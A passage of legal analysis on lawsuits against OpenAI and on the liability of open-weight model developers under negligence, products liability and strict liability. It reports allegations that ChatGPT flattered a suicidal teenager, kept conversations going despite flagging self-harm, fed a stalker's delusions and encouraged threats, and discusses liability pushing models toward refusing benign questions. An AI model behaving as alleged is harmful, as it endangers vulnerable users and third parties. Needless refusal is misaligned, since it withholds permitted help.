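Eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states also object to how it collected children's data. Texas filed a similar consumer protection suit, also in October, which Law360 reported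 in *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

A state suing over misleading claims does not usually have to prove that the chatbot caused any one person's death, so these suits avoid the hardest problem in the Raines' case. States could in principle bring similar suits against an open-weight developer that overstated its safety testing, but would find it hard to sue one that made no safety claims.

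### Linking the defect to the death

The Raines have to show that a defect in ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Showing that he talked to it for months and then died, or even that the conversations affected him, isn't enough. A jury must imagine the same boy using a version of ChatGPT without the defect and decide whether he would probably have lived.

Whether the defect caused Adam's death may depend on which defect the jury considers. If the defect was that ChatGPT continued the conversation after it had detected that Adam was suicidal, a safer version would have ended the conversation or alerted someone. OpenAI could reply that he would have opened a new chat or used another chatbot, but that argument is weaker against alerting someone than against ending the conversation. If the defect was sycophancy and long memory, the jury must ask whether Adam would have confided so much in a less agreeable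 assistant that did not remember earlier conversations. If the defect was a missing warning, the jury must ask what he or his parents would have done after reading one.

Both sides can use the 100 referrals to help. OpenAI can say that one more warning would have made no difference to someone who had ignored so many. The Raines can say that the referrals prove the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway. The Raines' argument seems stronger for the design claims, because they are asking for a system that would have done something other than repeat the referrals. OpenAI's argument has more force for the warning claims, at least for warnings to Adam, but his parents never saw the referrals.

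Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, and a harm can have several. The victim's unusual fragility is also no defense. But if Adam would have died when he did without ChatGPT, ChatGPT was not a cause, and his history is OpenAI's best evidence for that. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over similar evidence in the California social media cases, where lawyers disagree about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

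This explains why plaintiffs' lawyers value cases like that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose family sued in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. The absence of another explanation doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible, but it makes it harder for the defendant to use its easiest argument, that something else caused the death.

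The plaintiffs alleging delusions claim in their petition that ChatGPT can cause psychosis in people who did not expect it. They will also need experts to show that this happens at all before they can show that it happened to them. According to the petition, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Among so many people, thousands would have become psychotic while using it even if it were harmless.

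Suicide cases also raise the old question of whether the victim's own act breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who carelessly drives another person to suicide is liable only if that person acted on an impulse they could not control. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the distress need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide. The Raines will argue that the uncontrollable-impulse requirement should not protect the maker of a product designed to deepen a teenager's dependence. It is doubtful that such a design amounts to intending distress, since OpenAI presumably wanted its users to be content and to come back.

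To prove a design defect, it would be enough for a plaintiff to show that one version of the system encourages suicidal users much more often than another version that OpenAI could have released. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that language models may not fit the usual analysis of design defects, because no engineer programmed any particular reply and even developers can't explain exactly why a model produced it. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a plaintiff can compare the two versions without explaining any single reply.

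### How courts ease the burden

Courts recognize that nobody can know for certain what would have happened without the defendant's mistake, and they have several ways of helping plaintiffs prove causation. One is the inference that the appeals court accepted in *Zuchowicz*. If letting a chatbot flatter suicidal teenagers is negligent because it makes suicide more likely, and a teenager it flattered then dies by suicide, a jury could draw the same inference.

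In failure-to-warn claims, many states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning (the "heeding presumption"). Without it, a family would have to prove how the person who died would have responded to a warning that was never given. The defendant can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the victim ignored similar warnings, and OpenAI would no doubt cite the 100 referrals.

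The coordinated cases are in California, however, where plaintiffs can't count on the presumption. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a widow sued over her husband's suicide, claiming that Pfizer had not warned that its antidepressant Zoloft could make patients suicidal. The federal trial judge declined to presume that the husband's doctor would have heeded a stronger warning, because California courts had not adopted that rule. The widow lost because the doctor had not read the warnings Pfizer did give. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), the state's supreme court made such cases somewhat easier for patients, who can now win by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

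A chatbot company warns its users directly, so the families in the ChatGPT cases can themselves testify about whether a warning would have made a difference. Mathias's father has said that his son "wouldn't have touched it" had he known the risk. A jury may well believe a parent who says this, though it is easy to say afterwards. A warning about a local model would more likely be in its documentation on a model hub, where few teenagers or parents would look. Someone who went out of their way to download a model advertised as having no safeguards would also struggle to claim that a warning would have put them off.

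Ramakrishnan also proposes making carelessness easier to prove. When a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, he thinks a negligence claim should reach the jury even without other evidence that the developer was careless. Products liability already has a similar rule for obvious malfunctions, such as a new car whose brakes fail on the first drive. Encouraging a child's suicide would be a strong candidate for this rule. No court has yet adopted the proposal for AI, and plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model's behaviour caused the harm.

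### Terms of use and misuse

OpenAI's terms of use probably don't help it much as a contract. California law lets minors void most of their contracts, and it doesn't let manufacturers disclaim strict liability for consumers' injuries.

The terms are more useful as evidence that Adam misused the product. But in California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Teenagers routinely use apps without permission. It is also hard to argue that suicidal users were unforeseeable when OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refer them to help. OpenAI's best argument is that Adam broke the rule against getting around safeguards, but the strength of that argument depends on what he did and whether ChatGPT's replies suggested it.

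Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what a family recovers, because a jury may assign part of the fault to the user. The same applies to a model run locally. A developer's licence may prohibit harmful uses, but the prohibition suggests that the developer foresaw them.

### The evidence, and the same conversation on a laptop

Both sides in *Raine* rely on OpenAI's records. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) calls the documented messages in these cases striking, and the lawsuits would probably have attracted little attention without them. OpenAI's defence, including its count of referrals, is based on the same logs.

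The logs show what ChatGPT wrote, and other records suggest what OpenAI could have known. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. An internal flag is also central to the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the families say OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Michael Lines's 2026 suit against OpenAI includes a claim of negligent undertaking, which applies to someone who takes on a protective task and does it carelessly (Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026). Monitoring conversations for danger exposes a company to that claim.

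Chambers notes that design claims can give plaintiffs access to a company's internal testing and risk assessments, even in a case the company eventually wins. Updates can also provide evidence, because a user's conversations before and after can be compared. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) explains that the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, blame the upgrade to GPT-4o for his illness and suicide. If his conversations changed markedly after the upgrade, the logs should show it.

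Plaintiffs don't get all these records automatically. Suzanne Adams's estate says OpenAI refused to hand over her son's full chat history. But the records exist, and a judge can order OpenAI to produce them.

If Adam had held the same conversations with an open-weight model in a local runner, his parents might still have found a transcript, because some runners save chats to disk. They would have needed his device and perhaps his password, and if he had deleted the chats, they would have had no second copy to request. If they did find a transcript, the defendant could have questioned whether it was genuine, since some runners let users rewrite the model's replies.

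The family would have no moderation flags either. No company would have seen Adam's messages or known that he existed, so the family could not argue that someone had noticed the danger and carried on. They could still argue that the developer tested the model too little before releasing it. The developer would have records of that testing, but the family could demand them only after working out which model Adam had used and suing its developer in a court with jurisdiction over it. Such a court could be hard to find if the developer were a Chinese company.

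The local family would have one advantage, which is that a downloaded model file doesn't change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so outside experts who want to test the version Adam used will probably need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order. The local family would need enough data from the laptop to identify the exact file, system prompt, settings and any adapter. An expert could then run Adam's messages through the model thousands of times and count how often it encouraged him, and repeat the test without the adapter or with a different prompt. This would give the family better evidence about which part of the system was at fault than most of the ChatGPT plaintiffs are likely to get.

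If no record of the conversations survived, the family's lawyers might turn to *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool, and nobody saw how. California law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a warning sign, and it had done neither. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that publishes weights likewise gives up the chance to observe how the model is used. But the motel had broken a safety statute, and a family would have trouble finding one that requires a developer to monitor conversations on other people's computers.

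## The Florida State University shooting suits: duties to people harmed by a user

Most of the suits against OpenAI concern people who talked to ChatGPT themselves. In the suit by Suzanne Adams's estate, the user was her son, who then killed her. Like her estate, the people shot at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025 and their families must show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who weren't using its chatbot, and that it should pay for a crime someone else committed.

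### Who sued, and what they allege

Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, who was 20 at the time, of killing two people and wounding others. Ikner had pleaded not guilty when the first civil suit was filed in May 2026, according to TVP World's *OpenAI sued over alleged ChatGPT role in shooting*. In that suit, *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued Ikner and eleven companies in the OpenAI group. Ikner probably can't pay much, but that needn't reduce what she recovers. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's supreme court held that a negligent company can't reduce its share of the damages by blaming a criminal whose act it should have guarded against.

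Elizabeth Mall, an injured bystander, sued in the same federal court on 14 July, and Madison Askins filed a nearly identical complaint the same day. Both also named Sam Altman as a defendant. In August a survivor, Reese Gourley, brought a fourth suit, against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) describes this suit as sweeping.

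*Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that in the days and hours before the shooting, ChatGPT talked with Ikner at length about suicide, mass shootings, notoriety and the campus, and answered questions about guns. According to the complaint, ChatGPT did not adequately refuse, end the conversations or alert anyone. Mall blames many of the same design features as the Raines, including ChatGPT's sycophancy and memory. She also says OpenAI cut back its safety testing in the preceding months to release models faster.

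Some of Mall's evidence postdates the shooting. To show that engineers can adjust sycophancy, the complaint quotes OpenAI's announcement that it had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. The episode supports that point, but OpenAI released the update about a week after the shooting, so it can't have influenced Ikner. The complaint also quotes an August 2025 statement by OpenAI that human reviewers examine conversations when it detects users planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. Mall will need internal documents to show what OpenAI was doing in April.

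### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

In September 2026 OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarizes two of its arguments: a chatbot company isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No judge appears to have ruled on the motions by early December.

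Character Technologies made the same argument about products in *Garcia* and lost, though Judge Conway's ruling doesn't bind the court in Tallahassee. Her distinction between design and ideas would help both sides here. The plaintiffs could base a product claim on sycophancy, memory and the lack of any alert, which are design choices, but not on facts about guns, which are ideas. If ChatGPT counts as a product, it won't matter that the victims never used it, because Florida has let bystanders sue the makers of defective products since *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), in which a road grader struck a woman.

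### When another person's crime is the risk

American law doesn't ordinarily require people to stop someone else from committing a crime, so a stranger who overhears a plot on a bus can say nothing. But people who create a risk must take reasonable care over it, even if the risk is that someone else will commit a crime. Much therefore depends on how a court describes what OpenAI did. OpenAI says it failed to stop a man it had no duty to control, while the plaintiffs say it acted, because its own system wrote the replies to him. The plaintiffs' description seems more accurate for the replies, and OpenAI's for the failure to call the police.

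A deliberate crime can also break the chain of causation, but it usually doesn't when the risk of such a crime is the reason the defendant's conduct was careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord let a building's security lapse as crime there increased, and an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway. A federal appeals court held the landlord liable because the security was meant to keep intruders out. In 2003 a federal judge in New York used similar reasoning when he refused to dismiss claims that Boeing should have designed its cockpit doors to keep out the hijackers of 11 September 2001.

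OpenAI can hardly argue that violent users are unforeseeable, any more than it could argue that about suicidal users. But even when a danger is foreseeable, a company only has to take reasonable care. So the plaintiffs still have to say what a careful company's chatbot would have done with Ikner's messages.

Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) makes what is probably OpenAI's best argument, that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. OpenAI has also said that the information was publicly available and that ChatGPT did not encourage illegal activity. Hunters ask about guns, students ask about their campus, and many people ask about mass shootings after seeing one on the news. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so reporting every worrying combination of questions would overwhelm the police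 with false alarms. And if Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine, it is hard to show that ChatGPT made any difference. Mall's claim that he would have been "unable" to carry out the attack without it looks overstated.

The plaintiffs' best answer is that a search engine handles one query at a time, while ChatGPT had the whole conversation, including the messages about suicide, notoriety, guns and one particular campus, and tailored its replies to it. A shop assistant who heard all of that from one customer would stop answering questions. On this argument, the plaintiffs have to prove that a safer system would have refused to go on or sent the conversation to a reviewer, and that this would probably have prevented the shooting. They needn't prove that ChatGPT revealed anything secret. Prevention is difficult to prove, because a reviewer would have had to read the messages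 and persuade the police to act within days or even hours. Still, if the messages read together are as alarming as the plaintiffs say, a judge could reasonably let the negligence claims proceed.

A federal appeals court considered a free-speech defence in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Relatives of three murder victims had sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. Nobody could plausibly say the same of OpenAI. The plaintiffs can reply that a private exchange adapted to one man's questions is more like talking to an accomplice than publishing a book, although an accomplice knows what he is helping with.

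### Claims that depend on knowing about the user

A company that knows something alarming about a particular person can owe more than the general duty of care. It may be liable for negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person whom the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a drunk man, who shot his former girlfriend. Florida's supreme court held that she could sue the store. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother had begged a gun shop not to sell a weapon to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold her one anyway, the daughter killed her father, and Missouri's supreme court let the mother's claim go ahead.

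Negligent entrustment traditionally covers physical objects, and a ChatGPT account isn't one, but the reasoning fits a hosted chatbot rather well. A gun shop can refuse a buyer only at the sale, while OpenAI supplies its model with every reply and can stop whenever it learns something new about the user.

Duties to warn are less promising for the FSU plaintiffs. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient killed a young woman after telling his psychologist that he intended to. California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A Florida appeals court refused to adopt that rule in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because psychiatrists are poor at predicting violence. Florida has since passed a statute requiring mental health professionals to tell the police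 about certain specific threats, but OpenAI isn't a mental health professional, and Ikner's relationship with it didn't resemble a patient's with a therapist. The plaintiffs also don't appear to allege that he threatened anyone by name.

The plaintiffs could instead claim negligent undertaking, arguing that OpenAI had taken on the job of spotting dangerous users. Such a claim generally requires that the defendant made matters worse, took over someone else's duty, or led people to rely on its protection. Reliance would probably be hard to show, because few people on a campus count on OpenAI's moderation team to protect them.

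The main weakness in all these claims is that the plaintiffs don't seem to allege that any employee saw Ikner's conversations. Mall alleges that ChatGPT failed to flag them, and the complaint opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." If a human employee had read the same messages and given the same answers, a court would normally treat that employee's knowledge as the company's. It is an open question whether a company knows what only its software has processed. The families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting have a stronger case on this point because they allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account.

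The question also matters in Florida's suit against OpenAI. According to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, the state accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters, a claim that usually requires actual knowledge. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September, so OpenAI will have to answer it there (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)).

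### The San Francisco stalking case

In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the plaintiff says she warned OpenAI about her former boyfriend, a ChatGPT user, before she sued. She alleges that GPT-4o fed his delusions and helped him write false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) adds that he sent them to her clients. She also says the chatbot encouraged him to send her death threats.

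Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes what OpenAI allegedly knew. In August 2025 its automated system flagged the alleged stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. The next day a member of the safety team reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and restored it. Doe later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and she says it did nothing. The police arrested him in January 2026, but he was found unfit to stand trial and, according to Doe, left a mental health facility because of a procedural failure by the state. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Doe says about the review and the notice.

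Doe sued on 9 April. Four days later Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed her damages. A judge considering a temporary order looks mainly at how likely the plaintiff is to win and who would suffer more in the meantime. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed little burden on it.

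Doe's claim still looks stronger than those of the FSU plaintiffs. She was an identifiable target, a human reviewer had allegedly seen the account, and she had complained to the company herself, much as the mother in *Delana* had warned the gun shop. OpenAI could also identify the man's account, close it and hand over what he had written.

### When nobody upstream can see the user

If Ikner had put the same questions to a Qwen model running in LM Studio on his own computer, neither Alibaba, Hugging Face nor the maker of LM Studio could have known that he was dangerous, let alone warned the police. The companies know that some people who download models will commit crimes, but that isn't enough for negligent entrustment. New York's highest court rejected a similar claim against gun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) because the makers had no specific knowledge about the buyers who would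 misuse their guns.

If Doe's former boyfriend had used his own copy of an open-weight model, she would have had nowhere to send her notice of abuse. A judge could still have ordered him to leave her alone, but no company could have locked his copy or produced his logs. A user whom OpenAI blocks can also download an open-weight model the same day.

Someone closer to the user may know more than the model's developer. A university that runs an open model on its own servers can keep logs and close a student's account, so it is in much the same position as OpenAI. A friend who installs a model with no safeguards for a man who has just talked about hurting his ex-wife might face a claim for negligent entrustment, if a court accepts that the doctrine covers software. Even if the claim succeeded, the friend probably has little money to pay damages.

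A claim against the developer, the hub or the maker of the runner must concern something it did before the user typed anything. The plaintiff must argue that it was careless to release or distribute the model because crimes of this kind were likely to follow, and some proposals would bar even that claim. The FSU plaintiffs' argument about the whole conversation still partly applies, because a model can be trained to refuse even if no one is monitoring the conversation. The Boeing case also helps the plaintiff, because Boeing had sold the aircraft and did not control who boarded them. But a user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than a hijacker can redesign a cockpit door. If the model only repeated facts available in a public library, a jury would also have little reason to think that releasing it was careless.

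## Releasing the weights: the developer's liability for a model it no longer controls

A claim against the developer of an open-weight model has to concern what the developer did before or while publishing the weights. The teenager in Ramakrishnan's hypothetical, who harmed himself after talking to an inadequately tested open model, could make such a claim. The kinds of claim he can bring depend partly on why the developer gave the model away.

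### Commercial and non-commercial releases

Products liability covers only commercial distribution, but under section 20(b) of the current Restatement, that includes giving products away to promote "some other commercial activity", as when a cosmetics company hands out free shampoo. Ramakrishnan thinks an open release arguably qualifies if the developer was "commoditizing the complement", which means making one product free so people will buy another that goes with it. Alibaba, for instance, gives away Qwen and sells the cloud computing on which customers can run it. If the developer had no such motive, he thinks products liability almost certainly does not apply.

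Many releases fall in between. DeepSeek publishes weights and also charges to use its models on its own servers, so a lawyer could present the free copy as advertising for the paid service. A university group that posts a model alongside a scientific paper looks much safer. A startup may give away its first model when its only plan for making money is the hope that popularity will attract investors, and it is unclear whether that hope counts. The teenager's lawyers would want the company's emails and investor presentations, but they usually couldn't demand them until the claim had survived a motion to dismiss.

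Negligence applies whatever the motive, unless a judge makes an exception on policy grounds. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), for example, California's supreme court held that employers owe no duty to stop workers from bringing COVID-19 home to their families. The court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but feared the burden of so many lawsuits. An open-weight developer would have a weaker case for an exception, because testing how a model handles conversations about self-harm before release is much easier than controlling a virus.

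If products liability doesn't apply, the teenager mainly loses the consumer expectations test, which doesn't require him to prove carelessness. That loss would matter a great deal if the developer had tested the model carefully and it had still encouraged him. In Ramakrishnan's version the testing was inadequate, so a negligence claim may work about as well for him.

Ramakrishnan objects to applying products liability to every release, commercial or not, because it would also cover a hobbyist who puts a defective open model online in a small, free app. Suppose the model tells people where to find tall buildings even after they have shown clear signs of being suicidal. If the developer's free release counts as distribution despite the lack of a commercial motive, so does the hobbyist's app, and he becomes liable, as a shop would, for a defect he didn't create. Courts could make an exception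 for him, but Ramakrishnan warns that a long list of exceptions would make the law hard to predict.

This problem looks manageable because courts already exempt occasional sellers. The older Restatement gives the example of someone who once sells a neighbour a jar of jam. A judge could hold that a laboratory publishing a new model every few months is in the business of distributing models, while a hobbyist with one app is not. A fine-tuner with hundreds of uploads and a donations page would be harder to classify. The European Union faces a similar difficulty because its new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software only when it is supplied outside a commercial activity.

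### Why giving a model away is no defence

Open-source programmers have rarely had to worry about being sued. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2026) argues that the supposed immunity of open-source AI draws on the discredited doctrine of charitable immunity. American courts once refused to hear negligence suits against charitable hospitals, partly on the theory that donors had given their money to treat the sick and not to pay damages. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the doctrine in *Georgetown College v. Hughes* in 1942, and most states abandoned or limited it over the following decades. Choi thinks a company that gives away a model must take care to avoid harm, however much good the gift does, just as a hospital must when it treats people for free.

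*Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025) compares free software with donated food and blood. At common law, a donor's charitable motive made no difference to liability for tainted food. Legislatures later gave donors some protection. Under a 1996 federal statute, people who give apparently wholesome food to a nonprofit in good faith are liable only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Most states protect blood suppliers from strict liability but leave them liable for carelessness. These statutes support Choi's argument that generosity is not in itself a defence, since donors would otherwise hardly have needed them. Open-weight developers could ask legislatures for similar protection.

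The comparison works well for the teenager, who received something harmful and had no practical way to inspect it. It works less well when someone downstream retrains the model and removes its safeguards. People also know how to keep food safe, but nobody has a reliable method for making a language model safe.

Some people in the industry would put all the liability on application builders. Ramakrishnan cites the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who has argued that only specific implementations of a technology, not the underlying models, should give rise to liability. Choi rejects a similar proposal for ordinary software, one that would make commercial vendors inspect all the open-source code they use, because it ignores how people build and maintain software. Ng's rule has a further problem with local models, since the teenager talked to the model as the developer released it and there may be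 no application builder to sue except the maker of the local runner.

### The case for leniency

Open release has large benefits that the developer doesn't collect. Outside researchers usually need a model's weights, not just access through a hosted service, to study how it works internally. Ramakrishnan adds that open models can protect privacy and reduce the power of a few large companies. These benefits are not guaranteed. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out that technology giants can also use openness to entrench themselves, and adversaries can use it to save years of work.

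Choi is right that these benefits don't earn developers an exemption, but they do count when a jury decides whether a release was careless. The best-known version of the negligence test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution is keeping the weights private, B is large, because researchers and everyone else lose access. If the precaution is testing the model before publishing it, B is perhaps a few weeks' delay and some computing time. The benefits of openness therefore help a developer answer the claim that it should never have released the model much more than they help it answer the teenager's claim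 that it should have tested the model first.

A more serious worry is that jurors judge whether a developer was careful only after somebody has been hurt. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy warns that lay jurors may wrongly conclude that a safer design was feasible, and that AI companies may then find it impossible to buy liability insurance. The richest companies could cover their own losses, but smaller competitors might not be able to. This would be especially hard on a small open-weight developer, which may earn nothing from the model and can't recall it once claims arrive.

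The policy writer Dean Ball objects to tort law more generally. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that for a long time contracts mostly determined who paid for accidents. In the second part, he complains that judges, juries and scholars built strict liability largely without votes by legislatures or electorates, and that limits on liability tend to erode over the years. He compares the resulting payouts to a casino. Still, he thinks tort law probably applies to AI already, and that relying on the status quo is the riskiest course for developers.

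Ball would prefer to bring back contracts. AI systems acting for the developer and its business customer would negotiate terms for each use, with generous cover for a florist and less for a hospital. In return, the developer would be shielded from tort claims. A reader replied under the essay that the main dispute is about injured third parties, who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that the contracts could provide for compensating bystanders, but someone who downloads a free model doesn't negotiate a contract, and the developer receives no payment to fund compensation.

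He also describes a compromise that would suit open weights much better. An industry or public body would set out best practices, and a company that followed them would be largely safe from liability. A developer could then find out which tests it had to run before uploading a model. Ramakrishnan notes that judges can also reduce the uncertainty by ruling early in a weak case that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless.

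### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil thinks the negligence standard is too lenient on developers. His magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability as abnormally dangerous activities. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he also opposed a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, saying the moratorium would replace emerging accountability with a vacuum.

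Weil develops the argument in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan discusses. Under negligence, Weil says, a defendant is liable only for failing to take a reasonable precaution. If a model behaves dangerously in a way that current science can't predict or prevent, there was no such precaution, and the victim gets nothing. If the developer in the teenager's case had tested its model as well as anyone could, the teenager would bear the loss under negligence, even though the company chose to take the risk.

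Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless if the remaining danger is too great. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid remarked that people shouldn't play cricket at all in a place where they can't do so without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer who told a jury that nobody could have controlled its model would invite punitive damages. The argument is convincing where the developer knew that a serious danger remained, but Weil's rule would also help someone injured by a small risk that was reasonable to take.

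The two also disagree about misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet, and a university that carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases. A general rule of strict liability would make the original developer pay in both cases, and he doubts that any court would accept that.

The rule could instead cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan finds that line hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own presumably qualifies, but it isn't clear whether finding flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, is enough. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, and negligence law already takes that into account.

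Existing doctrine also excludes activities in common use. In an online comment quoting his own paper, Weil argued that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not common, because it takes enormous computing resources. Training does take those resources, but anyone with a decent laptop can run a small open model. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would further weaken Weil's argument.

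Strict liability would be particularly harsh on developers who release weights for free. A company that hosts its model can raise its prices to cover expected claims, but one that publishes weights may earn nothing from most of the people who use them. Weil responds that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer trains its model to behave. If the developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it would train the model to refuse those questions even if it received a grant. A subsidy targeted at particular behaviour might work, but he thinks running one would take a great deal of expertise.

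The difficulty of proving which model a criminal used gives developers a reason to prefer open release. It also affects the choice between the two rules. In a hypothetical case, a cyberattack would cost its victims $1 billion. If the developer hosts the model, there is a 1 percent chance that someone uses it for the attack, and the victims can prove it from the logs nine times out of ten. If the developer publishes the weights, the chance rises to 3 percent, but the victims can prove which model the attacker used only one time in five. Under strict liability, the developer would pay an average of $9 million if it hosts the model and $6 million if it publishes the weights, so publishing saves it $3 million even though it triples the risk.

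Under negligence, a careful host pays nothing, while a developer that published the weights without good reason still expects to pay $6 million, so the incentive now favours the safer choice. With different numbers, strict liability could discourage publication too. If publication made the attack five times as likely, for example, the expected cost of publishing under strict liability would be $10 million. The argument also assumes that a jury would recognise an unjustified release as careless.

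Courts could let victims recover without proving which model an attacker used. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, and they couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's supreme court let them recover from the manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. This approach would be hard to apply to open models. The DES makers used the same formula, so market share was a fair measure of the risk each created. Open models differ in how readily they help an attacker, and nobody knows how much people use each one on private computers.

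### What reasonable care requires before release

No court seems to have decided how much testing an open release requires. Ramakrishnan suggests measuring how often a model encourages self-harm and then training it to do so less. Short tests are not enough, because a model's safety training can become less effective during a conversation. An open-weight developer should arguably test more thoroughly than a host, since it can't fix copies people have already downloaded. It should also test the model without the monitoring software that would run alongside it on the developer's servers.

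Testing for deliberate misuse is harder because a careful developer would have to find out what the model can do once someone has trained its safeguards away. Ramakrishnan notes that people often discover the best ways of drawing out a model's abilities only after its release. A model that tests just below a dangerous level of capability may therefore exceed it a few months later, so a developer that intends to publish the weights needs to leave a safety margin.

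A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them secret. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel and colleagues, calls the division into "open" and "closed" AI a dangerous oversimplification inherited from open-source software. A developer can give the weights to trusted researchers while everyone else uses a hosted version, or it can release in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published its smallest GPT-2 model first and held back the larger ones. The teenager's lawyers could ask why the developer didn't host its model for a few months before publishing it, since real conversations might have revealed the problem while the company could still fix it.

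Publishing a model may still be reasonable even if it has certain dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model good at finding security flaws. Releasing it would help some attackers, but if similar models were already widespread, it might help defenders more. He says the actual balance is an open question.

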